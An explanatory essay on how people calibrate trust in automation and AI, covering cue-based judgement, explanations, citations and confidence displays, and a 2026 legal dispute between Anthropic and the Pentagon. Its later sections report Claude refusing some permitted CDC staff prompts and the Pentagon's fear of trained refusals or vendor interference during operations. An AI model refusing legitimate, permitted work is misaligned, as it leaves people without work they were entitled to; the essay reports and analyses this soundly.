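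Experienced operators can learn to rely on automation selectively. In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) observed signallers in four British rail centres who worked with software that sets routes for trains. Signallers seldom turn the software off completely. They more often disable it over one section of track, or set a route themselves before it can.

### Three layers of trust

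Operators don't come to a new machine without any expectations. Hoff and Bashir, who reviewed studies published between 2002 and 2013, divided trust in automation into three layers, which Jieun Lee describes:

- *Dispositional trust* is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, which can vary with personality, age and culture.
- *Situational trust* depends on the circumstances, including workload and perceived risk, and on the person's mood and self-confidence at the time.
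- *Learned trust* comes from knowledge and experience. Some of it exists before the first use, from a brand's reputation or from similar products, and the rest changes as the person sees how the system performs.

A doctor who is generally wary of software might still rely on a diagnostic tool during a busy night shift, then stop after it misses an obvious case. Disposition, situation and learning would each explain part of that behaviour.

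The layers also affect one another. Lee and See suggest that a small difference in initial trust could lead one person to turn a machine on and another to leave it off. The first person sees it work and comes to trust it more, while the second has no chance to see this. Two people with similar starting views could therefore end up with very different levels of trust in the same machine.

### Relying too much and too little

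Lee and See follow Parasuraman and Riley in calling inappropriate reliance on automation *misuse* and the rejection of useful automation *disuse*. One form of misuse is *automation bias*, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestions over other information, even when that information is correct. It can lead people to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, or to act on a false alarm. In one experiment, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut off an engine shut it off, though the same pilots insisted in an interview that they wouldn't.

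In experiments, people whose only job was to monitor automation caught almost all its failures, but people with several tasks missed many more. The results were the same with experienced pilots and with rare faults, although researchers had suspected that inexperienced participants or unrealistically frequent faults might explain them. Lee and See describe a later flight simulation in which participants had to track a target and manage fuel while an automated system monitored the engines. The automation did this throughout for one group, while the other group took over for 10 minutes partway through. Those 10 minutes substantially improved the second group's detection of later automation failures.

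Missing some failures isn't always a mistake, though. Checking takes time, and Moray argued that an operator who checks a reliable machine only occasionally may be weighing that time against the chance of a fault. On that view, to show that someone trusted a machine too much, researchers would need to know what else the person could have done with the time, as well as how many failures they missed.

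The opposite error, *algorithm aversion*, is the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it does better than the alternative. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues tested how trust responds to changing performance. Participants identified the dominant colour across 300 trials, with advice from an automated system. In one group, trust fell as the system's reliability dropped from 100% to 50%. Trust also fell in another group, where reliability rose from 50% to 100%, seemingly because the early mistakes outweighed the later improvement. But the participants had good reason to be wary of a system that started out wrong half the time, and people sometimes keep using a system after their trust in it falls.

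Lee and See cite evidence that people who expect automation to be perfect may stop using it once they find that it isn't. The level of reliability at which trust drops sharply varies, with estimates ranging from 60% to 90%. But people will use a machine with a fault they already know about, which suggests that telling them where it fails could prevent some disuse.

### What applies to present AI systems

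Some of these results still seem to hold. In a 2026 review, Everett and colleagues report that people quickly lose trust in an AI system when they see it make mistakes, especially on tasks they consider easy. They also report mixed evidence on whether making a system's workings easier to interpret increases trust. The mixed evidence makes sense, since a good explanation may reveal that the system is wrong.

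Pak, Rovira and colleagues (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, warn that findings from the period when automation was used mainly by highly trained people in specialised settings may not apply to consumer technology. Laboratory results may also fail to transfer, because most participants are novices with little at stake. Balfe and colleagues found that signallers' understanding of the software was the strongest dimension of trust, whereas laboratory studies had consistently pointed to reliability and competence. One plausible reason is that railway software has to be highly reliable before anyone will use it, so reliability no longer explains much of the difference in trust between signallers.

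The pump in the simulated dairy did only one task. A general-purpose AI system might draft a letter, summarise a contract and suggest a drug dose, and its accuracy could vary widely between these tasks. Its users would need to match their trust to each task far more than the dairy operators did. They may also misjudge which tasks it does poorly. Someone who sees it fail at simple arithmetic might stop using it for translation, which it does well, while someone impressed by its translations might trust its legal advice.

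Developers also update AI systems often, sometimes without the user noticing, which makes the user's past experience a weaker guide. Rittenberg and colleagues' results suggest that people who had a bad experience with an early version may stay wary after the system improves. Conversely, the equation from the dairy experiments suggests that trust that takes several weeks to adjust could stay too high for much of that time if an update makes the system worse.

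A chatbot's wrong answer can be as clear and well written as a right one, so users lose a warning they might otherwise have had. As with other cues, people may take good writing as a sign of competence. The dairy operators had no reason to consider whether the pump was sincere, but Everett and colleagues think sincerity has become more important in judging products like ChatGPT, which have a reputation for "lying" because they produce false statements.

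Perhaps the biggest difference is that users often can't check an AI system's output. The dairy operators could see how much milk they had produced, so they could adjust their trust to the results, however slowly. A patient who asks a chatbot whether a symptom is harmless may not learn for months whether the answer was right, and a programmer may never discover a subtle flaw in code that an AI agent wrote. In these cases, more experience with the system would not necessarily make the user's trust better calibrated, because the user would be judging the system by how often its answers *seemed* right. Balfe and colleagues note that when automation is more competent than its operator, the operator cannot evaluate its work directly and has to judge instead whether the automation is responsible.

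## How people judge a system from cues

A patient who asks a chatbot about a symptom cannot observe how trustworthy the chatbot is. The patient sees an answer, its tone, perhaps a link to a medical website, and the name of the company behind the product. Each of these is a *cue*, an observable piece of information from which someone infers trustworthiness. Experts depend on cues too. A regulator's test results cover only some of the cases a system will handle, so the regulator has to infer how it will do on the rest. Schlicker and colleagues compare this to judging personality, as when people infer that someone is an extravert from their talkativeness and colourful clothes.

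### Four steps from cue to judgement

Schlicker and colleagues' Trustworthiness Assessment Model adapts the psychologist David Funder's account of how people judge each other. For a judgement of a system to be accurate, four things have to go right:

1. *Relevance.* The cue must go along with how trustworthy the system really is. Results on the task in question usually do, while the popularity of the brand does so only weakly.
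2. *Availability.* The person must be able to get at the cue. The quality of the training data may matter a great deal, but users often have no access to it.
3. *Detection.* The person must notice the cue. A developer might describe the training data behind a faint link that hardly anyone opens.
4. *Utilization.* The person must interpret the cue correctly and give it the right weight. Lay people seem to be swayed more by a few experiences of their own than by large-scale tests.

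The melanoma classifier that is 80% accurate on dark skin could mislead a patient with dark skin at any of the last three steps. If the developer publishes only the overall accuracy of 90%, the figure she needs is unavailable. If the developer puts the 80% figure in an appendix, she may never notice it. If she does read it, she may still think 80% is a good score because she doesn't know how often dermatologists are right.

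People look for different cues because trustworthiness is relative to a person's standards. In an example from Schlicker and colleagues, Alice cares about privacy and reads the terms of service, while Bob accepts them without reading them.

Some cues describe a whole system and others describe a single answer. A user who knows that a tool is 95% accurate can't tell from that figure whether the answer on the screen is one of the 5% that are wrong.

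### An equation for the accuracy of a judgement

Schlicker and colleagues also draw on the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who pictured people as seeing the world through a "lens" of cues. Later researchers turned his idea into an equation. To use it, they might ask someone to rate 50 AI systems from the same set of cues, and then find out how trustworthy each system really was. They fit two models, each a weighted sum of the cues. One predicts the truth and the other predicts the person's ratings. The accuracy of the ratings, *r*, is their correlation with the truth:

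*r* = *G* · *Rₑ* · *Rₛ* + *C* · √(1 − *Rₑ*²) · √(1 − *Rₛ*²)

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, define the terms as follows:

- *Rₑ* is how well the cues predict the truth when weighted as well as possible. It is low if the cues are irrelevant or the good ones are unavailable.
- *Rₛ* is how consistently the person applies their own weights. It is low for someone whose ratings change with their mood.
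- *G* is the match between the two models' predictions, and so between the weights the person gives the cues and the weights they deserve. Someone who overlooks a cue gives it a weight of zero, so failures of detection lower *G* as well.
- *C* is the correlation between what the two models leave unexplained. It can rise above zero if the person picks up something useful that the researchers didn't include.

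Suppose *Rₑ* is 0.8, *Rₛ* is 0.9, *G* is 0.5 and *C* is 0. Because *C* is 0, the second term of the equation is also 0, and *r* is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.36. The available cues are good and the person applies a rule fairly consistently, but the rule weights the cues wrongly. For example, *G* would be 0.5 if only test results mattered but the person gave fluent writing about 1.7 times as much weight as test results (assuming the two cues are unrelated and on the same scale).

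If this person learned to weigh the cues perfectly, *G* would be 1 and *r* would double to 0.72. Becoming perfectly consistent without changing the weights would raise *r* only from 0.36 to 0.40. But good weighing can't make up for uninformative cues. If an interface showed little except its own styling and *Rₑ* fell to 0.2, *r* would be only 0.18 even with perfect weights.

Karelaia and Hogarth collected these statistics for 259 settings in which people had judged things like the weather or a job candidate's prospects. On average, *r* was 0.55, *G* 0.81, *Rₑ* 0.79, *Rₛ* 0.80 and *C* 0.05. *A Meta-Analysis of Judgment Achievement as Defined by the Lens Model Equation* reported a lower average accuracy, 0.42 across 43 tasks. These studies are older than chatbots, so the averages are only a rough guide to how well people judge AI.

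Karelaia and Hogarth also found that *G* averaged 0.88 in settings with two or three cues but 0.71 in settings with more, which suggests that crowding an AI product's screen with information could make people's judgements worse. The most effective feedback was information about how the cues related to the truth. A formula that applied each judge's own weights with perfect consistency would have scored about 0.64, better than the judges themselves. A hospital might therefore choose software more accurately if its staff used a fixed scoring sheet instead of their overall impressions.

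The equation doesn't capture one important kind of error, trusting every system too much. Because *r* is a correlation, someone who rated every system exactly 20 points too high would still rank them correctly and could score a perfect 1.

### When a cue warrants trust

People don't always weigh cues carefully. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) distinguishes systematic thinking, which means rigorously examining the information, from quick judgements that follow a rule of thumb. One such rule is that if a system can explain itself, it must be capable. People are more likely to use these rules when they lack the time, knowledge or motivation to examine a cue.

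Liao and Sundar say that a cue warrants trust if it meets three conditions. The developer must use it truthfully. It must reflect the system's ability, the intentions behind it or the way it works. And it must lead the intended users to trust the system about as much as they should.

The last condition means that whether a cue is good depends partly on who is using it. For example, people tend to take an AI system's agreement with their own opinion as a sign that the system is good. This may be reasonable for an expert, who is usually right, but a novice who does the same may share the system's mistake.

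A developer could check the last condition directly with Jacovi and colleagues' test for warranted trust, which involves changing the system and measuring trust again. Liao and Sundar accept that this is often too expensive. They suggest asking instead whether users are able and willing to examine the cue properly or, if not, whether the cue at least avoids triggering a poorly supported rule of thumb.

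They also warn that some prominent cues, such as an attractive design, shape trust without reflecting anything about the underlying model. Developers often can't remove these cues, because they serve other purposes, but can make them less conspicuous while people are forming their first opinion.

### A human-like manner

Schlicker and colleagues point out that a human-like manner can strongly affect how trustworthy a system seems, although a developer could add this cue to any system, regardless of what the system can do.

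In *Tricking into trusting?*, an experiment with 617 people, Krämer, Lamia and colleagues (2025) varied two human-like cues: whether ChatGPT showed "typing behavior" and whether it addressed the user personally. The typing made people trust ChatGPT's benevolence more. But the typing isn't evidence of benevolence, because the developer can switch it on or off without changing anything else.

Krämer, Kühn and Horstmann (2025), in *My AI is not My (Virtual) Friend*, report on human-like design cues that did not foster trust. So not every friendly chatbot gains undeserved trust, but when friendliness does raise trust, the extra trust has no basis in what the system can do.

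A confident, professional tone may be more of a problem, because it is a reasonable cue among people. A human adviser who knows little about a subject will often hesitate, but a chatbot may answer without hesitating. The University of Maryland's *Rethinking the "Charisma Trap" in Human-AI Interaction* describes research by Michelle Mazurek and collaborators on how chatbots' polished answers can lead users to mistake confidence for reliability.

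### How programmers judge code written by AI

Programmers who review each other's code have long relied on cues about who wrote it, and many of these cues are missing when AI writes the code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about how they review pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. Each respondent answered matched questions about changes written by people and those written mainly by AI. Of the respondents, 78% had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests.

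About 53% said their initial trust in human-written changes was high or very high, compared with 16% for AI-written ones. The cues behind that trust also differed:

| Cue | Share using it for human authors | Share using it for AI authors |
|---|---|---|
| Author's track record | 77.9% | Not applicable |
| Familiarity with that part of the code | 72.5% (the author's) | 44.1% (the prompter's) |
| Author's level of experience | 59.6% | Not applicable |
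| Size of the change | 45.0% | 57.7% |
| Expertise of the person prompting the AI | Not applicable | 57.5% |
| Reputation of the AI tool | Not applicable | 32.3% |

Respondents selected an average of 4.33 cues for human authors and 3.76 for AI authors. Nearly half (48%) chose fewer cues for AI, while 22% chose more. Slight differences between the two lists of options may account for some of the drop. Rahman and colleagues also caution that respondents may have chosen familiarity less often for AI partly because of the wording, since the question for human authors was about the author and the one for AI was about the person giving the AI its instructions.

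Using fewer cues doesn't necessarily make a judgement worse. If a colleague only prompted an AI to write the code, a reviewer may be right to ignore that colleague's track record, because it is less relevant to the code's quality. But the reviewer then needs another cue, and respondents were more inclined to look to the person who wrote the prompt than to the AI tool's reputation.

Tests also seemed to be a less convincing cue for AI-written code. When asked what most often convinces them that they have checked a change enough, 41% of respondents chose tests of the risky behaviour for human authors, but only 24% did for AI authors. The share who chose their own reasoning through the critical cases rose from 29% to 55%. One likely reason is that an AI system may have written the tests as well as the code, and some respondents complained that such tests were superficial. Even so, respondents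 were more likely to run or inspect tests for AI-written code than for human-written code when checking complicated logic.

Of the 158 respondents who explained why AI-written changes were harder to approve, 46 mentioned code that looks right but is wrong. Tidy code from a colleague may suggest care, but code from an AI system can be tidy even when it doesn't work.

The survey records what reviewers say they do, which may differ from what they actually do. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept revisions labelled as human or AI work. The label had no clear effect on their decisions, but more complex code led them to accept more incorrect revisions. Reviewers may therefore be less strict with AI-written code in practice than they believe.

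### Explanations

An explanation is a cue about a particular answer, so it could help people spot wrong answers. To test whether it does, researchers need to measure how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones, with and without explanations. If explanations raise both rates equally, they make people more likely to accept answers but no better at telling which answers are right.

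Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, did this with hard science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high school graduates, who could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem. Each saw eight AI answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every answer they judged correctly. There were 25 people in each of five groups:

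| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 6 points |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74% | 58% | 16 points |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66% | 51% | 15 points |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75% | 54% | 21 points |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 21 points |

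Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong. Their figures don't quite support this, because the full reasoning produced an equally large gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones. The full reasoning mostly led people to accept more right answers, while the arguments for and against also led them to accept fewer wrong ones, which would matter more to someone asking about a drug dose. Each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

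An explanation can seem more informative than it is. Participants rated the one-sided argument the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, even though a different model wrote it after the AI had answered. Whether participants found an explanation helpful was also a poor guide to whether the answer was right. When they found the model's full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and 44% of those they accepted were wrong.

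Showing people the underlying evidence may work better than explaining the answer. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked AI-generated answers using a full document, passages that a search tool had retrieved from it, or an AI explanation of whether the document supported the answer. People worked faster with the retrieved passages than with the full document, with comparable accuracy. They were also quick with the AI explanation, but they relied on it too much and made more mistakes. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises a study by Kim and colleagues with similar results, in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced their reliance on wrong ones.

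### Citations

People can use a citation to check an answer only if they look at the citation. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got relevant citations, and others got links taken at random from other people's questions.

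Citations raised trust even when they were random, though less than when they were relevant. Participants checked citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations. When they checked random citations, they rated their trust in the answer at 7.55 out of 10, about the same as the 7.73 for answers without citations. Checking may have removed the undeserved trust, but people who were already suspicious may also have been more likely to check.

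*What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), a survey of students, found that overall trust in ChatGPT correlated most strongly with confidence in its ability to provide references, even though those references are known to contain errors.

The design of a citation can make checking easier. *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports that people engaged with sources substantially more when the evidence appeared beside the AI's output than when they had to follow a link. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot for analysing website visits. If it reports that 31.3% of users abandoned their shopping carts, a reader can hover over the number to see which visitors it counted and how it reached the figure.

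Two experiments with 90 people each tested this. In one, every claim was correct, and people rated the claims as more accurate with these citations than with no explanation. In the other, some claims contained errors, and people rated the wrong claims as less accurate with citations than with either computer code or no explanation. The citations moved ratings in the right direction in both cases, though the two results come from separate experiments. They probably helped because they showed the steps where an error would appear, which a bare link does not do.

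### Expressed doubt

A system could also indicate how likely its answer is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) studied the gap between a model's confidence in its answers and people's confidence in them. According to UC Irvine (2025), where Steyvers works, people generally overestimated how accurate the models were, and explanations that conveyed uncertainty could help them tell right answers from wrong.

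People don't agree on what a confidence figure means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight users of AI chatbots for *When Should I Trust This?* Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, some as the share of the answer that was accurate, and some as the share that came from the cited source. Confidence figures are meant to guide users' checking, but one user thought high confidence meant that the system had already double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

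Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people a chatbot's answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with various indicators of confidence or sources. The indicators had a small effect on what people thought of the chatbot, and the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. People were sceptical of the medical answers whichever indicator they saw. This suggests that a confidence indicator matters most when users have no other way to judge an answer, which is also when they are least able to notice that the indicator is wrong.

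A system can also decline to answer. *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) studied a research assistant that draws on more than 4,000 World Bank reports and cites them by page. When the reports don't support an answer, it replies "I don't know" and gives a reason. More than 2,200 people used it over five months. In interviews, users said these refusals helped them understand what the system covered. The interviews can't show whether these users became better at spotting its wrong answers.

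## What different parties need before they trust

People who use a chatbot can at least read its answer before deciding what to do with it. Many other parties depend on AI systems without that chance. A job applicant may learn only that a company has turned them down, and an insurer may see only the claims filed after something goes wrong.

The table outlines what eight parties need before they trust AI. It is a simplification, since one person can belong to several of these groups, as a doctor is also a patient and a voter.

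| Party | What it could lose | What it must know | Signal it seeks | Can it check the signal itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End user | Health, money, privacy | Whether this answer is right | Sources, expressed doubt | Sometimes, by reading the source |
| Domain professional | A client's safety, a licence, a reputation | Where the tool beats their own judgement | Test results, colleagues' experience | Partly, on cases they can solve alone |
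| Deploying organisation | Money, lawsuits, customers | How the tool performs on its own cases, and who pays for failures | Trial results, certificates, contract terms | Partly, with a trial of its own |
| Person subject to a decision | A job, a loan, a treatment | Whether AI played a part, and how to contest the result | Notice, usable reasons, a route of appeal | Rarely |
| Developer | Sales, reputation, damages | What customers will do with the system | Contracts, usage records | Often not, once a customer runs the system |
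| Regulator | Public safety, its own credibility | Whether the system meets the legal standard | Test records, incident reports, audits | Partly, where the law gives it access |
| Insurer or investor | Money | How often failures happen, and how much they cost | Claims history, audits | Seldom, for a new kind of system |
| General public | Safety, rights, livelihoods | Who controls the system, and within what limits | Laws, independent watchdogs, the press | Hardly ever |

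The parties with the most at stake often have the fewest ways to check whether an AI system is trustworthy. A hospital can test a diagnostic tool on last year's scans, for which it already knows the answers, but a patient can't. The developer is in the table because it also has to trust people, including customers whose use of its product it may not be able to see.

Parties also disagree about what matters. *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making* (Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by Jakesch and colleagues in which people who worked on AI considered values such as fairness less important, on average, than the general public did. It also cites research on microlending (making very small loans) in which different definitions of fairness led to decisions that favoured the people affected, the people using the system or the organisation behind it.

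### What practitioners expect and what applicants want

Vereschak and colleagues interviewed seven AI practitioners, who design, build or deploy systems, and seven "decision subjects", who are affected by decisions others make with AI. The practitioners came from seven companies, in fields that included law, medicine and finance. Five of the decision subjects had applied for jobs, one for a loan and one for access to a service. The interviews averaged about 50 minutes. Two researchers labelled the transcripts independently, compared their labels and grouped them into themes.

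Both groups cared a lot about the people around a system, apparently more than about its technical features. One practitioner said that users who help design a system can trust it before it exists because they trust the team. Other practitioners said that users listen to earlier users. Decision subjects paid more attention to the people using AI on them. One job applicant thought employers should at least say that they use such a system, so that nobody loses a chance because they don't know how it works.

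The two groups disagreed about explanations. Three practitioners thought that explaining a recommendation would help people judge how good it was, though another pointed out that people trust planes and cars without knowing how they work. The decision subjects who discussed explanations saw little use in them. One said that anyone with time to go through the explanations would have made the decision themselves. Three practitioners also wanted to be open about how their teams worked, for example how they prepared their data, but no decision subject mentioned this as a reason for trust.

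Practitioners and decision subjects disagreed similarly about education. Practitioners wanted the public to know more about AI in general, while decision subjects wanted to know about the particular system making decisions about them. One decision subject could not see how general sessions about AI would help her or anyone else in her position.

Both groups wanted systems to be more interactive, but for different reasons. Practitioners wanted users to be able to explore a recommendation and ask for more detail, while decision subjects wanted to negotiate. The loan applicant wanted to point out facts that the system had overlooked, and others complained of being treated as statistics or filtered out.

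These differences make sense given what each group can do. A doctor who reads an explanation can still accept or reject the recommendation, but a rejected applicant sees it after the decision has been made, so it is useful mainly if it helps them challenge the decision or do better next time. A developer who assumed that everyone wanted what users want could spend heavily on explanations and still give applicants no reason to trust the system.

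Members of both groups thought certification would increase trust. Five of the seven decision subjects said this depended on who issued the certificate.

With only 14 people, the study can show that these needs exist but not how common they are. Vereschak et al. recruited some participants through friends and colleagues, and four of the seven decision subjects had a background in computing or engineering. Practitioners and decision subjects may also disagree partly because they were asked different questions. Practitioners described how they try to win other people's trust, while decision subjects described their own.

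### Conditional trust in a virtual doctor

For a larger study, *Trustworthy enough?*, Schlicker, Lechner and colleagues conducted 51 interviews with 65 people about one kind of system, a virtual doctor that ran on a large language model. Some participants did not trust it at all and some trusted it completely, but many trusted it only under certain conditions.

The researchers traced these differences to several causes. Participants compared the virtual doctor with different alternatives. For example, it may impress someone who compares it with searching the web but seem inadequate to someone who compares it with a specialist. Participants also weighed its risks and benefits differently, held it to different standards, and had their own informal theories about how such systems work. They noticed different cues and interpreted them differently.

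The participants' judgements also depended heavily on whether third parties had helped develop and test the system. This fits what the decision subjects said about certificates. Patients can't test a virtual doctor themselves, so it is reasonable for them to ask who has tested it.

### What surveys can compare

Conditional trust is hard to capture in a survey. Someone who would let a virtual doctor explain a test result but not choose a drug has no good answer to the question "Are you willing to trust AI?" The global survey that Everett and colleagues cite partly avoids this problem because it also includes questions about particular uses of AI, such as healthcare.

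Such a question also leaves unclear whom or what people are trusting. One practitioner told Vereschak and colleagues that trustworthiness was less about the AI than about a person's relationship with the organisation that makes it. A respondent might think that a chatbot is usually right and still expect its maker to misuse their data. Unless a poll asks about the AI and its maker separately, pollsters can't tell whether a fall in trust means that people have noticed more errors or have come to dislike the companies.

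Comparisons between countries are even less reliable. The word "trust" doesn't have an exact equivalent in every language. Vereschak and colleagues conducted interviews in only three languages and still asked native speakers to check their translations. People in different countries may also use rating scales differently, with some more willing to choose the extremes. They may also think of different products when they hear "AI".

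The choice of respondents can even reverse a ranking of countries. Suppose half the adults in country A are regularly online, and 70% of them trust AI, compared with 40% of the rest, so 55% of all adults there trust it. In country B, everyone is online and 60% trust AI. An online survey would put A ahead by 10 percentage points, although B is ahead by 5 among all adults.

High trust in AI in a country could reflect good experiences and strong laws, or a lack of news about failures. Even a perfect ranking of countries by trust would therefore not show which country's people had judged AI correctly.

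### What developers promise to businesses and to users

Some developers publish behaviour specifications, which set out how their models should act. Anthropic calls its specification for Claude a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has described the constitution's contents as "normative principles, like balancing helpfulness against harm avoidance", according to the D.C. Circuit's ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a dispute between the company and the Pentagon.

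These documents have to reassure two groups. Businesses that build products on a model want it to follow their instructions every time, and the people who use those products want to know that the businesses can't turn the model against them.

Under the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, businesses may customise and restrict what Claude does, but they may not direct it against the basic interests of the users it is serving. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rank instructions by source, with OpenAI's own overriding rules first, then the business's instructions, then the user's. Protection for users therefore has to come from rules that businesses can't override.

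Suppose a phone company tells its assistant not to discuss cancelling a contract, and a customer asks how to cancel. Under either document, the assistant would normally follow the company's instruction. Anthropic's constitution adds that Claude should tell the customer there is something it can't help with, so that they can ask elsewhere. If the company told Claude to say that cancelling was impossible when it wasn't, Claude should refuse, because the lie would harm the customer. These rules give the company a product it can control within limits and the customer a minimum of honesty, but both still need evidence that the model follows them.

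A restriction that suits most users can also get in the way of a customer with unusual needs. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its staff's prompts. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to make the model usable for the agency's work. The court found no sign that the agency thought the limits were malicious or even careless. Government lawyers still cited the incident repeatedly when Anthropic and the Pentagon went to court.

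### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Department of Defense had good reason to think it knew Anthropic well. Its security agency had vetted the company for 18 months before granting it a top-secret clearance. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, and in July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this time, the terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

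In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be, and that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

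On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. He said he would otherwise designate the company a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from military systems. He also said he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which would treat Anthropic as essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

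Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

The restrictions plausibly reassured people who might one day be targets of surveillance or autonomous weapons. Everett and colleagues report that people strongly distrust and disapprove of using autonomous weapons in military strikes, largely because they see the weapons as less moral than human soldiers. Many groups also supported Anthropic in court, including employees of OpenAI and Google, retired senior military officers, civil liberties organisations, Catholic ethicists and investors who describe themselves as "values-led". Some of them may not have agreed with the restrictions and may have objected mainly to how the government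 treated the company.

The Pentagon saw the same restrictions as a danger. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote in a memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations, and that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He said the risk had grown because Anthropic insisted on limits beyond the law, wanted a role in approving operations, attacked the department through the press and questioned the use of Claude in an active operation.

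The America First Policy Institute filed the only brief supporting the government in the Washington case. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow there, argued that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but shouldn't become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". This argument doesn't assume that Anthropic has bad intentions. A commander who depends on a system needs it to work during an attack, and a well-meant refusal could lead to deaths just as a malicious one could.

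In the dispute over the "approval role", the two sides interpreted the same offer differently. At a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the restrictions. Anthropic was offering to be more flexible, but Michael described the offer as having to seek a company's authorisation in the middle of an operation.

### What Anthropic could control

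Anthropic could limit the use of Claude in three ways, each with different consequences for trust:

- *Training.* Anthropic trains its models to refuse some tasks, such as making biological weapons. The customer receives a model with these tendencies already in it.
- *Monitoring.* On the commercial version, safeguards can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, a monitor only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see.
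- *Contract.* The usage policy states what customers may not do. For the Pentagon's work, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not see directly how the Pentagon was using the model.

The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. Deployed models don't change on their own. To update one, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before approving. The government had based much of its risk assessment on the claim that Anthropic had secret access, but it backed away from that claim during the case.

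This is strong evidence against the fear that Anthropic could switch Claude off during a battle. It is weaker evidence against the fear that a model would refuse an unexpected request because of its training, since Anthropic shapes that behaviour before delivery. Testing should reveal common refusals but could miss rare ones. The court noted that the government's official record did not discuss this testing or explain why it would be inadequate.

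The same facts weaken the reassurance the restrictions offered the public. Anthropic could not see whether the Pentagon was using Claude for mass surveillance. Someone who trusted the contract to prevent this was therefore relying largely on the Pentagon to keep its word, and otherwise on any refusals Anthropic had trained into the model.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in California and Washington because the Pentagon had used two different laws against it. The California court ruled for Anthropic on August 27, 2026. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25.

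| Question | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Whose actions can create a supply chain risk under the law? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Did the Pentagon have adequate grounds? | No, it had no clear basis for thinking Anthropic would sabotage its model | Yes, Anthropic builds in restrictions that had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users |
| Did it violate free speech? | Yes, it punished Anthropic for its criticism | No, it acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
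| Did Anthropic get a fair process? | No, it should have had a chance to respond beforehand | Yes, it got prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision |

The disagreement is partly explained by the different wording of the two laws. The law in the California case covers the risk that an adversary may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system, while the one in the Washington case covers the risk that any person may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation so as to disrupt its use. A developer that openly trains its model to refuse certain tasks is hard to describe as an adversary subverting a system, but it might fit the broader wording of the second law.

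The judges also drew different conclusions from the same events. The D.C. Circuit said a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. The California court found that the incident consisted of a comment that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a software supplier. It found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop the operation. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object.

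The California court also thought the government's behaviour was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had considered treating Anthropic as essential to national security only days before he declared it a threat. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The government later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model, in several sensitive areas.

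By the end of the California case, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The court said this left "trust" as the only factor specific to Anthropic. The government said it could not trust the company to ensure the integrity of its models because the company had been hostile in the press and had criticized the Pentagon's views. The court ruled that the government could choose another supplier but could not impose sweeping penalties mainly for that criticism.

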